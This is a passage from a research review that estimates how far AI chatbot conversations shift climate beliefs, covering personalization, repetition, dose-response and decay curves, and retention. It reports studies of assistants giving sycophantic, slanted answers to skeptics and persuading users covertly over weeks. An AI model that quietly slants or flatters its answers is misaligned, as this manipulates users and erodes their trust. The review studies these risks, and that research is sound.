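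People may also differ in how readily they accept the same information. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), US adults used ChatGPT to evaluate climate claims. Those who accepted the scientific consensus more strongly tended to give higher credibility ratings. The reported results are correlations, so they can't show how much ChatGPT changed anyone's mind, but they suggest that an accurate answer may have less effect on the people it contradicts.

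### How climate compares with other subjects

The broadest pooled estimate comes from the AI Trials Observatory, Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg's regularly updated review of randomized trials on generative AI and the accuracy of people's beliefs. Velez and colleagues report that in its November 2026 release, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 SD across nine trials. The reductions were similar in the two experiments on the Trump and Kirk theories, at 0.38 and 0.37 SD.

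The 0.45 SD effect from the conspiracy trials may not carry over to climate. A conspiracy theory often depends on a few specific claims that a model can rebut one by one, while climate skepticism can also express distrust of regulation or loyalty to a political group. The trials also measured the specific belief discussed in the conversation, and the Queensland result suggests that effects on general climate skepticism are smaller.

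Effects can also be much larger than 0.45 SD when opinions are less settled. In a separate survey experiment on universal basic income, Velez and colleagues found that one persuasive conversation moved opinion by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5. Most Americans have heard far less argument about that policy than about climate.

AI conversations appear to shift vaccine beliefs in the same direction as climate beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models addressed skepticism about both. But climate and vaccine skeptics are often different people, so a vaccine forecast should take its effect size from vaccine trials.

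The climate trials may also be out of date, since newer models can be more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with professional canvassers and other expert persuaders. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, puts the models' advantage at about 5 points. An earlier review by Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, found models and humans about equally persuasive on average. However, a comparison with humans doesn't show how persuasive a model is relative to no message, because the model and the human could both have large effects or both have small ones.

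What participants know about AI also affects how much a chatbot persuades them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) pools experiments in which some people read a short warning before talking to a persuasive chatbot. Those who read no warning moved an average of 8.4 points in the chatbot's direction (95% interval 0.5 to 16.3). The warnings cut the persuasive effect by 48% without clearly reducing general trust in AI. Two trials could therefore find quite different effects from the same conversation if only one told participants what the chatbot was trying to do.

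Results can also depend on how researchers measure beliefs. Many conspiracy trials ask people to explain a belief, then rate it, then talk to the chatbot. Explaining a belief can expose gaps in one's reasoning, so the first rating may depend on whether it comes before or after the explanation. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study that removes one element of these conversations at a time, tests this by changing the order of the explanation and the first rating. Including a control group whose members also explain their beliefs avoids most of this problem, but a simple before-and-after comparison does not.

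### What personalization adds

Hackenburg and colleagues provide the most precise estimate of what personalization adds. Their three experiments included 76,977 British adults, who either discussed one of 707 political positions with a model or were in a comparison group. For some conversations, the researchers gave the model the person's starting opinion and written reasons for it. They also trained some models on personal data such as age, gender, ideology and party, and had other models use that data to choose the most persuasive of several possible replies.

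Across these methods combined, personalization added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a base effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. No single method added more than 1 point. By comparison, telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.3 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither customizing a message nor making it interactive was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. It reports one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on school education with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's view in a generic message, a message based on the person's traits and beliefs, or one of two kinds of six-turn conversation. All four approaches shifted people's views, by roughly 2.5 to 4 points on average.

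These two results are compatible. Argyle's team designed its experiments to detect differences of 2 points or more. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of participants needed, so detecting a difference of 0.43 points would take about (2 ÷ 0.43)², or 22, times as many participants, around 40,000 per experiment.

Some studies report a benefit from targeting, but they often measure something other than changes in belief. Remshard and colleagues describe research in which ChatGPT messages matched to people's psychological traits influenced their preferences for advertisements and climate appeals. People may prefer an appeal without changing their minds about climate. Velez and colleagues mention another trial, in which targeted messages clearly changed opinion on an immigration policy when other messages didn't, but on basic income even randomly chosen messages worked.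 Targeting may therefore help with some subjects and not others.

Other studies do not isolate the effect of personalization. In Proma, Pate and colleagues' *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), 1,265 people rated political statements and then saw other participants' responses. In the treatment group, a personalized bot's response replaced one of the three human responses. Beliefs moved toward the truth by 0.35 points on a five-point scale with the bot and by 0.10 without it. But the bot was also told which statements were true and drew on a large collection of news articles, so a generic bot with the same information might have done just as well.

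The effect of personalization is also hard to isolate in a conversation, because people reveal their views as they talk. A model given no information about a skeptic can still answer the objection they raise in their second message. Trials like Hackenburg's therefore measure what a profile adds to the information people volunteer anyway. Argyle's comparison of two single messages avoids this problem but included too few people to detect a small difference.

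In all these experiments, the model kept the same goal for a given person and used personal information only to argue for it. An assistant that tells a skeptic that scientists disagree has changed its message to suit the skeptic. The 5% gain is a reasonable guide to how much more persuasive an accurate answer might be when it uses a rancher's drought instead of a generic example, but not to how much a slanted answer would change the rancher's opinion.

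### Answers that agree with the user

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested this more directly. GPT-4 talked with 1,968 people about issues such as housing and immigration. The researchers told GPT-4 to strengthen a person's stated view, weaken it, or discuss something non-political. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their views, but the study found no evidence that GPT-4 could increase it.

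One possible reason is that many people are already near the top of the confidence scale. Someone at 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 points but can fall by 95. People may also have heard the arguments for their own side many times, while the arguments against it are newer to them.

However, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), which examines how users rate sycophantic assistants, cites a 2025 paper by Rathje and colleagues titled *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. That paper is a reason not to assume that agreement has no effect. Extremity and confidence are different measures, because a person can take a more extreme position without feeling surer of it.

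*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) has a design closer to what this forecast needs. It compares a more sycophantic chatbot with a baseline version and a control condition, although it studies decisions such as how to vote. For climate, comparing sycophantic answers with baseline ones would be more useful than comparing agreeing answers with hostile ones, because people who don't get a tailored answer normally get a standard one.

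Participants can also find it harder than researchers intend to tell whether a chatbot agrees with them. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) used chatbots that agreed or disagreed with participants and supposedly belonged to their own political side or the other one. Most people recognized the chatbot's position, but they did so less often when it disagreed, possibly because it was so polite. A user might likewise think that a friendly assistant shares their doubts even when its answer is accurate.

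An agreeing answer could have more effect on undecided people. Costello and colleagues had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The model could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and false claims showed no consistent disadvantage. Participants rated the model that argued for the theory as more informative, and they trusted AI more after talking to it. A mistaken guess about a Cautious user could therefore do more harm than a correct guess about a Dismissive one, who has less room to become more doubtful.

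Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its power to promote conspiracy theories. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. This suggests that falsehoods would be more damaging than a slant made from true statements. But an accuracy instruction may help less on climate, because a misleading answer like the rancher's four paragraphs on natural cycles needs no false statements.

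The trials of opposing answers still show how much less a skeptic could move toward the science if a tailored answer replaced the standard one. The newspaper trial suggests that the difference could be around 0.2 SD if a tailored answer removed all the persuasive content of a well-chosen article. Most tailored answers change much less than that.

The standard answer is already close to what the Alarmed think. A tailored answer could still exaggerate the danger or leave out uncertainty, but it has little room to increase their belief in human causation, which 88% already held in 2008.

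### Which groups move most

In the trial with skeptics, Czarnek and colleagues found that the conversation substantially reduced Republicans' reservations, though less than those of Democrats and Independents. Starting beliefs did not change how well the conversation worked. These results support forecasting similar effects across segments, with a somewhat smaller effect for those that contain many Republicans.

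The newspaper trial suggests a larger difference among skeptics. Tohidi and colleagues found that the articles increased support for climate policy among weaker skeptics, while strong skeptics had mildly negative emotional reactions. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), a study of 336 people, similarly suggests that moderates were easier to convince in conversation and that people with extreme views could become more entrenched when a chatbot disagreed with them, though this part of the study was exploratory.

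The conspiracy trials are less consistent. In the Kirk experiment, the conversation worked somewhat better on people with stronger initial belief. Someone who started 20 points higher lost about 3 points more, after accounting for the change in the control group. In the Trump experiment, starting belief made no clear difference.

None of these trials reports effects for each of the Six Americas. A forecaster could first assume the same effect for every segment, then halve it for the Alarmed and the Dismissive, who were the least willing to change their opinions in 2008. If the two forecasts differed greatly, uncertainty about how effects vary by segment would matter.

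### From a slanted answer to a change in opinion

One experiment comes close to measuring the effect of slant. Before their main trial, Velez and colleagues paid 2,922 people to discuss social media with an assistant, which presented social media more positively to some and gave others a balanced appraisal. The positive version moved opinion by 0.168 SD (95% interval 0.095 to 0.240) relative to the balanced one. Since both groups discussed the same subject, the difference comes from the slant of the answers rather than from having a conversation.

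To use this with an audit, a forecaster needs to know how far apart the two versions were on the audit's stance scale. Suppose an auditor scored them 6 points apart on the scale from −10 to +10. Each point of slant would then be worth:

0.168 ÷ 6 = 0.028 SD

In the audit example from the previous section, tailoring made answers to the Dismissive 1.23 points less supportive of the science. The estimated effect of one conversation on their opinion would be:

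−1.23 × 0.028 = −0.034 SD

On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30, that is about 1 point. If the assistant had the information needed to tailor its answer in only 40% of conversations, the average effect would fall to about 0.4 points. If the two social media versions were really only 3 points apart, each of these effects would double.

The calculation assumes that opinion changes in proportion to slant and that climate beliefs are as easy to change as opinions on social media. Climate beliefs are probably harder to change, particularly among the Dismissive. A trial could directly measure how much a given difference in slant changes opinion by giving skeptics either a standard climate answer or a tailored one, both already scored for stance.

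## Whether more exposure produces more change

Based on the social media experiment, one tailored conversation might move a Dismissive person by about −0.034 SD. Someone who asks about climate once a month would have twelve such conversations in a year, which could move them twelve times as far as the first, or hardly any further. Existing experiments give some clues, but most varied something other than the number of climate conversations.

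### Three ways the effect could add up

A dose-response curve shows how the size of an effect depends on the dose. If the dose is n, the number of conversations, three simple candidates for the total effect are:

linear: effect = b × n

logarithmic: effect = a × ln(1 + n)

saturating: effect = maximum effect × (1 − e^(−k × n))

On the linear curve, every conversation adds the same amount, b. On the logarithmic curve, each adds less than the one before, but the total keeps growing. The saturating curve levels off at a maximum, at a rate set by k. In the table below, the first conversation changes opinion by 0.03 SD on every curve, and k is 0.5.

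| Curve | First conversation adds | Tenth conversation adds | Total after 10 | Total after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.030 SD | 0.030 SD | 0.30 SD | 3.0 SD |
| Logarithmic | 0.030 SD | 0.004 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.20 SD |
| Saturating | 0.030 SD | 0.0003 SD | 0.08 SD | 0.08 SD |

The linear curve can't hold over many conversations. On a 100-point scale with an SD of 30, a shift of 3 SD would be 90 points, and no number of conversations is likely to produce one that large. But the curve could be a good approximation for the first few conversations, which are all that most people would have.

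The choice of curve also determines how much the distribution of conversations among users matters. In the central exposure estimate, the average chatbot user has 1.2 climate conversations a year. If these are spread at random among users and none of the effect fades, the average effect per user is 0.036 SD on the linear curve and 0.029 SD on both the logarithmic and saturating curves. If one user in ten has all the conversations, the linear average is still 0.036 SD, but the logarithmic average falls to 0.011 SD and the saturating average to 0.008 SD.

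### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The longest test of repeated political persuasion by a chatbot is Velez and colleagues' experiment on universal basic income (UBI). They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email and gave them an assistant with web search, file uploads and voice. For the first four weeks, the assistant said nothing special about UBI, so that people could get used to the assistant. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

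In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided the 3,160 participants into three groups. The covert group (1,422 people) had the quietly persuasive assistant for the next eight weeks. Another 1,106 kept the ordinary assistant. The remaining 632 also kept it, but in the final survey they had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI, while everyone else talked about autumn.

The covert persuasion had an effect of 0.034 SD, about a tenth of the 0.36 SD effect of the single open conversation. Even the complier effect, 0.068 SD, was less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

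Much of the exposure came late. After five weeks, a third of the covert group had encountered UBI. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home screen. The share rose to 60% in the remaining three weeks, though not every mention supported the assigned side. They estimate that reaching as many people would otherwise have taken 11 more weeks.

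Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect, with estimates between −0.020 and 0.023 SD. But each estimate had a standard error of 0.017 to 0.020, so a gradual rise to 0.034 SD would have been hard to detect.

### What the dose comparison leaves open

Velez and colleagues also checked whether people who received more persuasion changed more. Because the treatment itself might have changed what people talked about, they compared people by predicted exposure rather than by how much persuasion they actually received. To predict exposure, they replayed each person's pre-treatment conversations with the persuasive assistant and counted how often it would have raised UBI. The third of people with the highest counts later had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third.

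The estimated effect was no larger among people with more predicted openings. It changed by −0.003 SD for each standard deviation increase in predicted openings, with a 95% interval from −0.045 to 0.038. The paper concludes that more of the treatment did not produce a larger effect. That matches the estimate, but the interval is also consistent with a substantial dose effect.

To see how much room, suppose the linear curve is correct. The covert group averaged 1.21 persuasive conversations, so each would be worth:

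0.034 ÷ 1.21 = 0.028 SD

The effect in the top third should then exceed that in the bottom third by:

(1.87 − 0.78) × 0.028 = 0.031 SD

In a bell-shaped distribution, the averages of the top and bottom thirds are about 2.2 standard deviations apart. The linear curve therefore predicts an increase of 0.031 ÷ 2.2, or 0.014 SD, for each standard deviation of predicted openings. That is well inside the interval. An effect of 0.077 SD per conversation, nearly three times the linear estimate, would also be consistent with it. An experiment would need roughly 45,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of 0.014 SD.

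The comparison between thirds has another weakness, because the researchers randomized the persuasion only within each third. People who often talk about money and jobs may have thought more about UBI than people who rarely do. That could make them harder to persuade, which would hide an effect of the extra conversations.

Another comparison in the same experiment provides weak evidence that more exposure does produce more change. UBI came up in an average of 3.0 conversations for initial opponents, whose assistant argued for it, and 1.8 for initial supporters, whose assistant argued against it. The covert effect was 0.057 SD among opponents and 0.022 SD among supporters. Opponents were not easier to persuade in general, since the open conversation moved them less (0.22 SD, against 0.42 SD for supporters). However, the assistant often conceded the benefits of UBI before arguing against it,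 so supporters heard weaker arguments as well as fewer of them.

### One long conversation or several short mentions

The covert arguments were short. In a typical conversation where the assistant raised UBI, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. This suggests that how fully an argument is made matters more than how often it appears, but the experiment changed several things at once.

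Length alone probably doesn't explain the gap in effect. About 44% of the covert group received at least one argument, and those people had 2.7 persuasive conversations on average. At 54 words each, that comes to about 150 words, or 70% of the length of the open conversation, but the effect was less than a fifth as large. This estimate is rough because it treats medians as averages and counts only sentences that name UBI.

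Timing explains some of the difference. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but a covert argument might have been weeks old by the final survey. Yet even among people who had an opening for UBI within 24 hours of that survey, the estimated effect on those who received an argument was 0.14 SD, only about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. This isn't a clean comparison, because those people selected themselves by what they chatted about.

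The rest may come from attention. In the open conversation, UBI was the only subject, and people had to respond to what the assistant said. Someone who asked for help with a household budget could skim a sentence about UBI. A forecaster should therefore record both how many conversations mention climate and how much of each answer is about it.

Going into more depth also seems to have diminishing returns. The persuasive conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments averaged seven turns and nine minutes. If each reply was half as long as the 200-word message they tested separately, a conversation contained three or four times as much text as the message but changed opinions only about one and a half times as much. Conversations also don't always change opinions. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) compared fixed statements, a standard chatbot and a personalized one in discussions of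 50 controversial topics with 266 people, and found that their opinions barely shifted.

### Hearing the same claim again

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, even when the repetition adds no new argument. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* describes the effect as robust for people aged 5 to 80 and for material including trivia, news headlines and rumors.

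Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, tested whether repeating claims about climate makes people believe them more. In two experiments, Americans saw a series of claims for eight seconds each. About 15 minutes later, they rated the truth of those claims and some new ones on a scale from 1 to 6. The main analyses included only people who accepted climate science, 47 in the first experiment and 110 in the second.

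These people rated new skeptical claims at 2.88 in the first experiment and 3.02 in the second. Seeing a skeptical claim once before raised its rating by 0.48 points in the first and 0.63 in the second. Claims that agreed with climate scientists gained about as much. The effect also appeared among the Alarmed, although only 36 of them took part.

Repetition didn't overturn anyone's general view. People rated even repeated skeptical claims as slightly less true than scientific claims they were seeing for the first time. Jiang and colleagues had too few skeptics to test whether repeating the science makes it seem truer to people who reject it. Half of the skeptical claims in the first experiment were true, like the statements about natural cycles in the rancher's answer. An assistant that remembered his doubts and mentioned those cycles every time he asked about drought could make them seem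 more important without saying anything false.

To find out how the effect grows, Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and asked them to rate their truth a week later. A logarithmic curve described the ratings better than a straight line did. They didn't test a saturating curve, but it can be fitted to the average ratings from their second experiment, which had 57 participants:

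| Times seen | Average rating (1 to 6) | Best linear fit | Best logarithmic fit | Saturating fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 | 4.06 | 3.84 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.26 | 4.10 | 4.07 | 4.26 |
| 9 | 4.78 | 4.38 | 4.60 | 4.79 |
| 18 | 4.72 | 4.70 | 4.82 | 4.79 |
| 27 | 4.87 | 5.02 | 4.95 | 4.79 |

Seeing a statement once raised its rating by 0.62 points, and seeing it another 26 times added only 0.61. Of the three curves, the saturating one fits best, partly because it has one more adjustable parameter than the others. Five averages are too few to choose between it and the logarithmic curve, but both fit better than the linear one.

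These participants saw all the repetitions in about an hour, whereas a typical user's climate conversations would be months apart. But Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, still found the effect a month after people first saw the statements.

Repetition can also reduce persuasion. Hassan and Barber describe an earlier experiment in which a newspaper interview repeated one claim about microcredit up to seven times. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect that someone was trying to persuade them, which lowered their belief. Hassan and Barber also cite a review of advertising in which attitudes improved over about ten exposures and then worsened. None of the three curves includes a decline like this.

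Users in the UBI experiment were somewhat more likely than the comparison group to say that the assistant felt biased (0.12 SD), and less willing to keep using it (0.11 SD). An assistant that agrees with its users may avoid both effects.

### Trials that last for days or weeks

A few trials have followed people through repeated conversations with personalized assistants, mostly to study trust and attachment. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, 992 people talked with a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The model had a profile from a long questionnaire for one group, summaries of earlier conversations for another, and no personal information for a third.

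Most of the changes came from repeated use. In all three groups, people felt closer to the model with each session and rated it as more competent and useful. Personalization did affect whether people accepted the model's advice, unexpectedly making them less accepting at first. After the first session, the group with questionnaire profiles scored 0.39 points lower than the group without personalization. The gap shrank by about 0.05 points with each further session, so about half of it remained by the fifth. A one-session trial would have overstated how much personalization reduced the model's influence after a week.

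The group with conversation summaries also accepted less advice after the first session, when there was nothing yet to remember. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions telling the model to personalize may have caused this. A climate trial should therefore give both groups the same instructions wherever possible and change only the information about the user.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial, in which 2,028 British adults talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and another 1,506 talked to one only once. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to vary how strongly it encouraged a relationship with the user. People became most attached when the encouragement was moderate, and less attached when it was strongest.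 If slant works in a similar way, doubling the slant of an answer might not double its effect, and a very slanted answer could change opinions less than a moderately slanted one.

One result from Kirk and colleagues suggests that some beliefs change only after repeated exposure. After four weeks, people who used the friendlier models believed more strongly that AI is actually conscious, by 4.9 points on a 100-point scale. In the single-conversation study, the difference was 0.9 points and could easily have been chance. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one conversation or many, and they questioned the single-conversation group a month later. A single conversation may have changed beliefs just as much, but the effect could have worn off by then. Giving the model a memory of past chats had little effect on most outcomes.

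*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) reports on Talk2AI, the closest trial to climate opinion. In the trial, 770 Italians had four weekly conversations with LLMs about climate change, health misinformation or math anxiety, and each person kept the same topic throughout. After every session, they rated how convinced they still were of their initial arguments. The ratings typically moved by about 10 points out of 100 between sessions, and people who started out highly convinced rarely became much less so. They were more willing to say that the conversations had changed their opinion than to lower their conviction rating.

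This doesn't show that three extra conversations had no effect. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), everyone had conversations and gave their first rating only after the first one. If that conversation caused most of the change, the later ratings would look stable. Only 29% of the people who registered remained in the final data, and they may have been unusually patient or enjoyed debating a chatbot more than most people would. The data are public, so a forecaster could at least check whether conviction in the climate group fell from one week to the next.

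### From basic income to climate

Velez and colleagues chose UBI partly because few Americans have firm views on it. They expect covert persuasion to have even less effect on a more polarized subject. Climate is more polarized, and many people have held their views on it for years.

The open conversations in *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues* showed that people with firm views can still shift. The UBI experiment gives a rough idea of how much firmness matters. The effect of the open conversation fell by 0.078 SD for each point between a person's starting view and the middle of the five-point scale, or by about 0.16 SD for someone at either end. The pattern was no longer clear when the researchers left out people who started neutral, so it is weak evidence for reducing the estimates for the Alarmed and the Dismissive.

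The covert assistant had to wait for an opening and could add only a sentence or two, whereas someone who asks whether humans are causing warming has chosen the subject and will probably read an answer devoted to it. A tailored climate answer therefore resembles the open conversation more than a covert mention in depth and attention, so a forecaster who used 0.034 or 0.068 SD for climate without adjustment might underestimate the effect.

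On the other hand, climate conversations would be rarer. The covert group had about 65 conversations per person during the experiment. If climate came up in 0.5% of them, as in the central exposure estimate, there would be about 0.3 climate conversations per person, compared with 1.21 persuasive UBI conversations.

### A trial that varies the number of conversations

A direct test would randomly assign people to have one, three or ten climate conversations. Within each group, half would get answers tailored to their views, and half would get the same claims and emphasis as everyone else. The difference between the halves would be the effect of tailoring at that number of conversations.

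Everyone should use the assistant equally often, with conversations on unrelated subjects making up the difference. Otherwise, people assigned to ten climate conversations would also know the assistant better and might trust it more. The last climate conversation should fall on the same day for everyone, so that people assigned more conversations don't appear to change more only because they had one more recently. The researchers should also compare people by the number of climate conversations they were assigned, even if they completed fewer, because those who finish all ten are probably more interested in climate than those who drop out.

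With 1,000 people in each of the six groups and the precision that Velez and colleagues achieved, the margin of error on each effect would be about 0.04 SD. If the first conversation had an effect of 0.03 SD, the linear curve would predict 0.30 SD after ten conversations, and the other two would predict 0.10 and 0.08. The trial could easily distinguish the linear curve from the other two, but it couldn't distinguish those two from each other. A group assigned to 30 conversations would help, since their predictions would then be 0.15 and 0.08. Detecting the effect of the first conversation would take about 3,600 people per group.

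The choice between the logarithmic and saturating curves matters mainly for people who ask often, because the two give almost the same result for one or two conversations a year.

Assigned conversations may also affect people differently from those they start themselves. To stay closer to ordinary use, researchers could show suggested climate questions on the home screen to a random half of users in both the tailored and uniform groups. Suppose the suggestions raised the average from 0.3 to 1.3 climate conversations per person, and the effect of tailoring grew from 0.01 to 0.03 SD. Each additional conversation would then add 0.02 SD to the effect, assuming people read answers they were nudged to ask for as attentively as answers they wanted anyway.

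## How long the change lasts

The effects estimated so far describe opinion soon after a conversation. Someone who asks about climate once a year is weeks or months past the last answer for most of that year, so a forecast also needs retention, the share of the initial shift that remains at a later measurement. Two trials of AI conversations measured retention for climate skepticism. In one, about a third of the shift remained after a month, and in the other, none remained after two weeks.

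### What the follow-ups found

Czarnek and colleagues estimate that 35% to 40% of the effect of their climate conversations remained after one month. Remshard and colleagues put the figure at about 36%. They also report that the effect Hornsey's team found on general climate skepticism had disappeared after two weeks, though Scimex reports only that the effects tended to shrink over time.

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports the most durable result. In the first experiment, 774 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed. On a 100-point scale, belief fell 16.8 points more among those who discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo than among those who chatted about something else. Over the next two months, belief changed by only 0.03 points (95% interval about −2.2 to 2.3).

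Shifts in political opinion faded faster. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again a month after two sets of conversations about UK policies and found that 36% of the effect remained in one and 42% in the other. Lin and colleagues tested conversations about US presidential candidates, and about a third of that shift remained some weeks later, according to Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions*. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has the longest follow-up, five to ten months. In that study, the effect of AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), while the effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

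In *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, Sevi and Mekik found that GPT-4 could lower people's confidence in their political views by about 4 points, and that the effect was still present 10 to 21 days later. Two trials on less political subjects, *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) and *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), found that the effects had not faded after two weeks. The table also includes the social media experiment by Velez and colleagues, who surveyed people six more times after removing the slanted instructions.

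| Trial | Subject | Delay | Share of effect left | Follow-up sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czarnek and colleagues | Climate reservations | 1 month | about 36% | – |
| Hornsey and colleagues | Climate skepticism | 2 weeks | none | – |
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | about 100% | 86% of participants |
| Velez and colleagues | Social media | 3 weeks | 58% | 52–66% of participants, depending on the survey |
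| Velez and colleagues | Social media | 9 weeks | 16% | as above |
| Sevi and Mekik | Confidence in political views | 10–21 days | persisted | 1,293 people |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | UK policies | 1 month | 36% and 42% | only people who answered both surveys |
| Lin and colleagues | US candidates | some weeks | about a third | – |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | UK policies | 5–10 months | 14% | about 69% of participants |
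| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* | Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | 102% | 400 people in the trial |
| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | Moral judgments | 2 weeks | about 120% | about 50 people |

These percentages are less precise than they look, because each is one uncertain number divided by another. In the humility trial, for example, the effect was 0.187 points both times, but the margin of error on the change was 0.09, so the true retention could be anywhere from about 50% to 150%.

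The same problem may explain some of the disagreement on climate. Suppose a conversation moves skeptics by 0.10 SD, and the follow-up has a margin of error of 0.10 SD. If 36% of the effect remained, it would be 0.036 SD, and the researchers would probably miss it. Hornsey's comparison group had also read a press release about climate science, so the gap between the groups could have closed partly because the press release had a lasting effect too. Testing whether the gap between groups shrank is better than checking whether it is significant on each date. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) reports this test for 444 people who answered both right after a conversation and two weeks later.

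Part of tailoring's effect on skeptics is that they miss the gain a standard answer would have produced. If 64% of that gain would have faded within a month, this loss also shrinks by 64% in that time.

### Half-lives and repeated conversations

The simplest model is exponential decay, in which the effect loses the same fraction of what is left every day:

effect after t days = initial effect × e^(−rate × t)

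If 36% remains after 30 days, then:

rate = −ln(0.36) ÷ 30 = 0.034 a day

half-life = ln(2) ÷ 0.034 = about 20 days

On this curve, 13% of the effect remains after two months and less than 2% after four.

Now suppose the person has an equally effective conversation every 30 days. Just after the second one, the total is 1 + 0.36 = 1.36 times a single effect. Just after the third, it is 1 + 0.36 × 1.36 = 1.49. The total stops growing when each month's fading cancels out what a new conversation adds:

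level just after each conversation = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.36) = 1.56

The level falls to 0.56 just before the next conversation and averages 0.98 over the month. Surveys reach people at random points between conversations, so the average is the figure to compare with survey data. The average is much lower for people who rarely ask about climate. In the central exposure estimate, a chatbot user has 1.2 climate conversations a year, which gives a long-run average of 0.10 times a single effect.

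### Why one follow-up isn't enough

An effect might also drop quickly and then level off. Someone could forget most of an answer within days but keep one point from it for years. A curve for this needs two unknowns, the plateau and the rate at which the rest fades:

effect after t days = initial effect × [plateau + (1 − plateau) × e^(−rate × t)]

A single follow-up can't determine both how much of the effect is permanent and how fast the rest fades. All three curves below pass through 36% of the initial effect at 30 days. In the low-plateau curve, 14% is permanent and the rest fades at 0.045 a day. In the high-plateau curve, 36% is permanent and the rest fades at 0.2 a day. The last three rows are multiples of a single conversation's effect.

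| | Exponential | Low plateau | High plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left after 7 days | 79% | 77% | 52% |
| Left after 30 days | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| Left after 60 days | 13% | 20% | 36% |
| Left after 300 days | 0% | 14% | 36% |
| Just after 12 monthly conversations | 1.56 | 2.84 | 4.96 |
| Just after 60 monthly conversations | 1.56 | 9.56 | 22.2 |
| Average level after five years of 1.2 conversations a year | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.17 |

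By the earlier estimate, one tailored conversation moves a Dismissive person by 0.034 SD. After a year of monthly conversations, the total shift would be 0.05 SD on the exponential curve and 0.17 SD on the high plateau. After five years, it would still be 0.05 SD on the exponential curve but would reach 0.76 SD on the high plateau. The 0.76 SD figure is hard to believe because it assumes that the sixtieth conversation works as well as the first and that the effect remaining at the plateau never fades.

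The choice of curve matters even for people who rarely ask. At 1.2 conversations a year, the high-plateau curve gives a result after five years that is more than 20 times that of the exponential curve. A forecaster with only a one-month follow-up should therefore use more than one curve.

### Evidence on the shape of the decay

The ten-month follow-up in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* is hard to reconcile with simple exponential decay. The one-month trial by Hackenburg and colleagues also tested political persuasion on British adults, and by its higher figure, 42% of the effect remained after a month. If the decay were exponential, the half-life would be 24 days. An effect of 12.9 points would then shrink to about 0.002 points in ten months, but the follow-up found 1.9.

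This comparison combines trials that used different models and issues, and the researchers did not preregister the ten-month follow-up. But even the bottom of its 95% interval, 0.4 points, is far above the exponential prediction. The low-plateau curve fits both trials because its parameters come from their retention rates, 36% at one month and 14% at ten. It is probably the best of the three curves for a long forecast, although the remaining 14% might still be fading slowly. Some effects may also disappear. In a separate trial of charity appeals, the AI's effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

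A climate experiment without AI also found that the effect faded more slowly over time. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) tested an inoculation message, which warns people about a misleading claim before they encounter it. The 1,825 participants saw a petition suggesting that scientists disagree about human-caused warming, either immediately, after about 8 days or after about 29 days, depending on their group.

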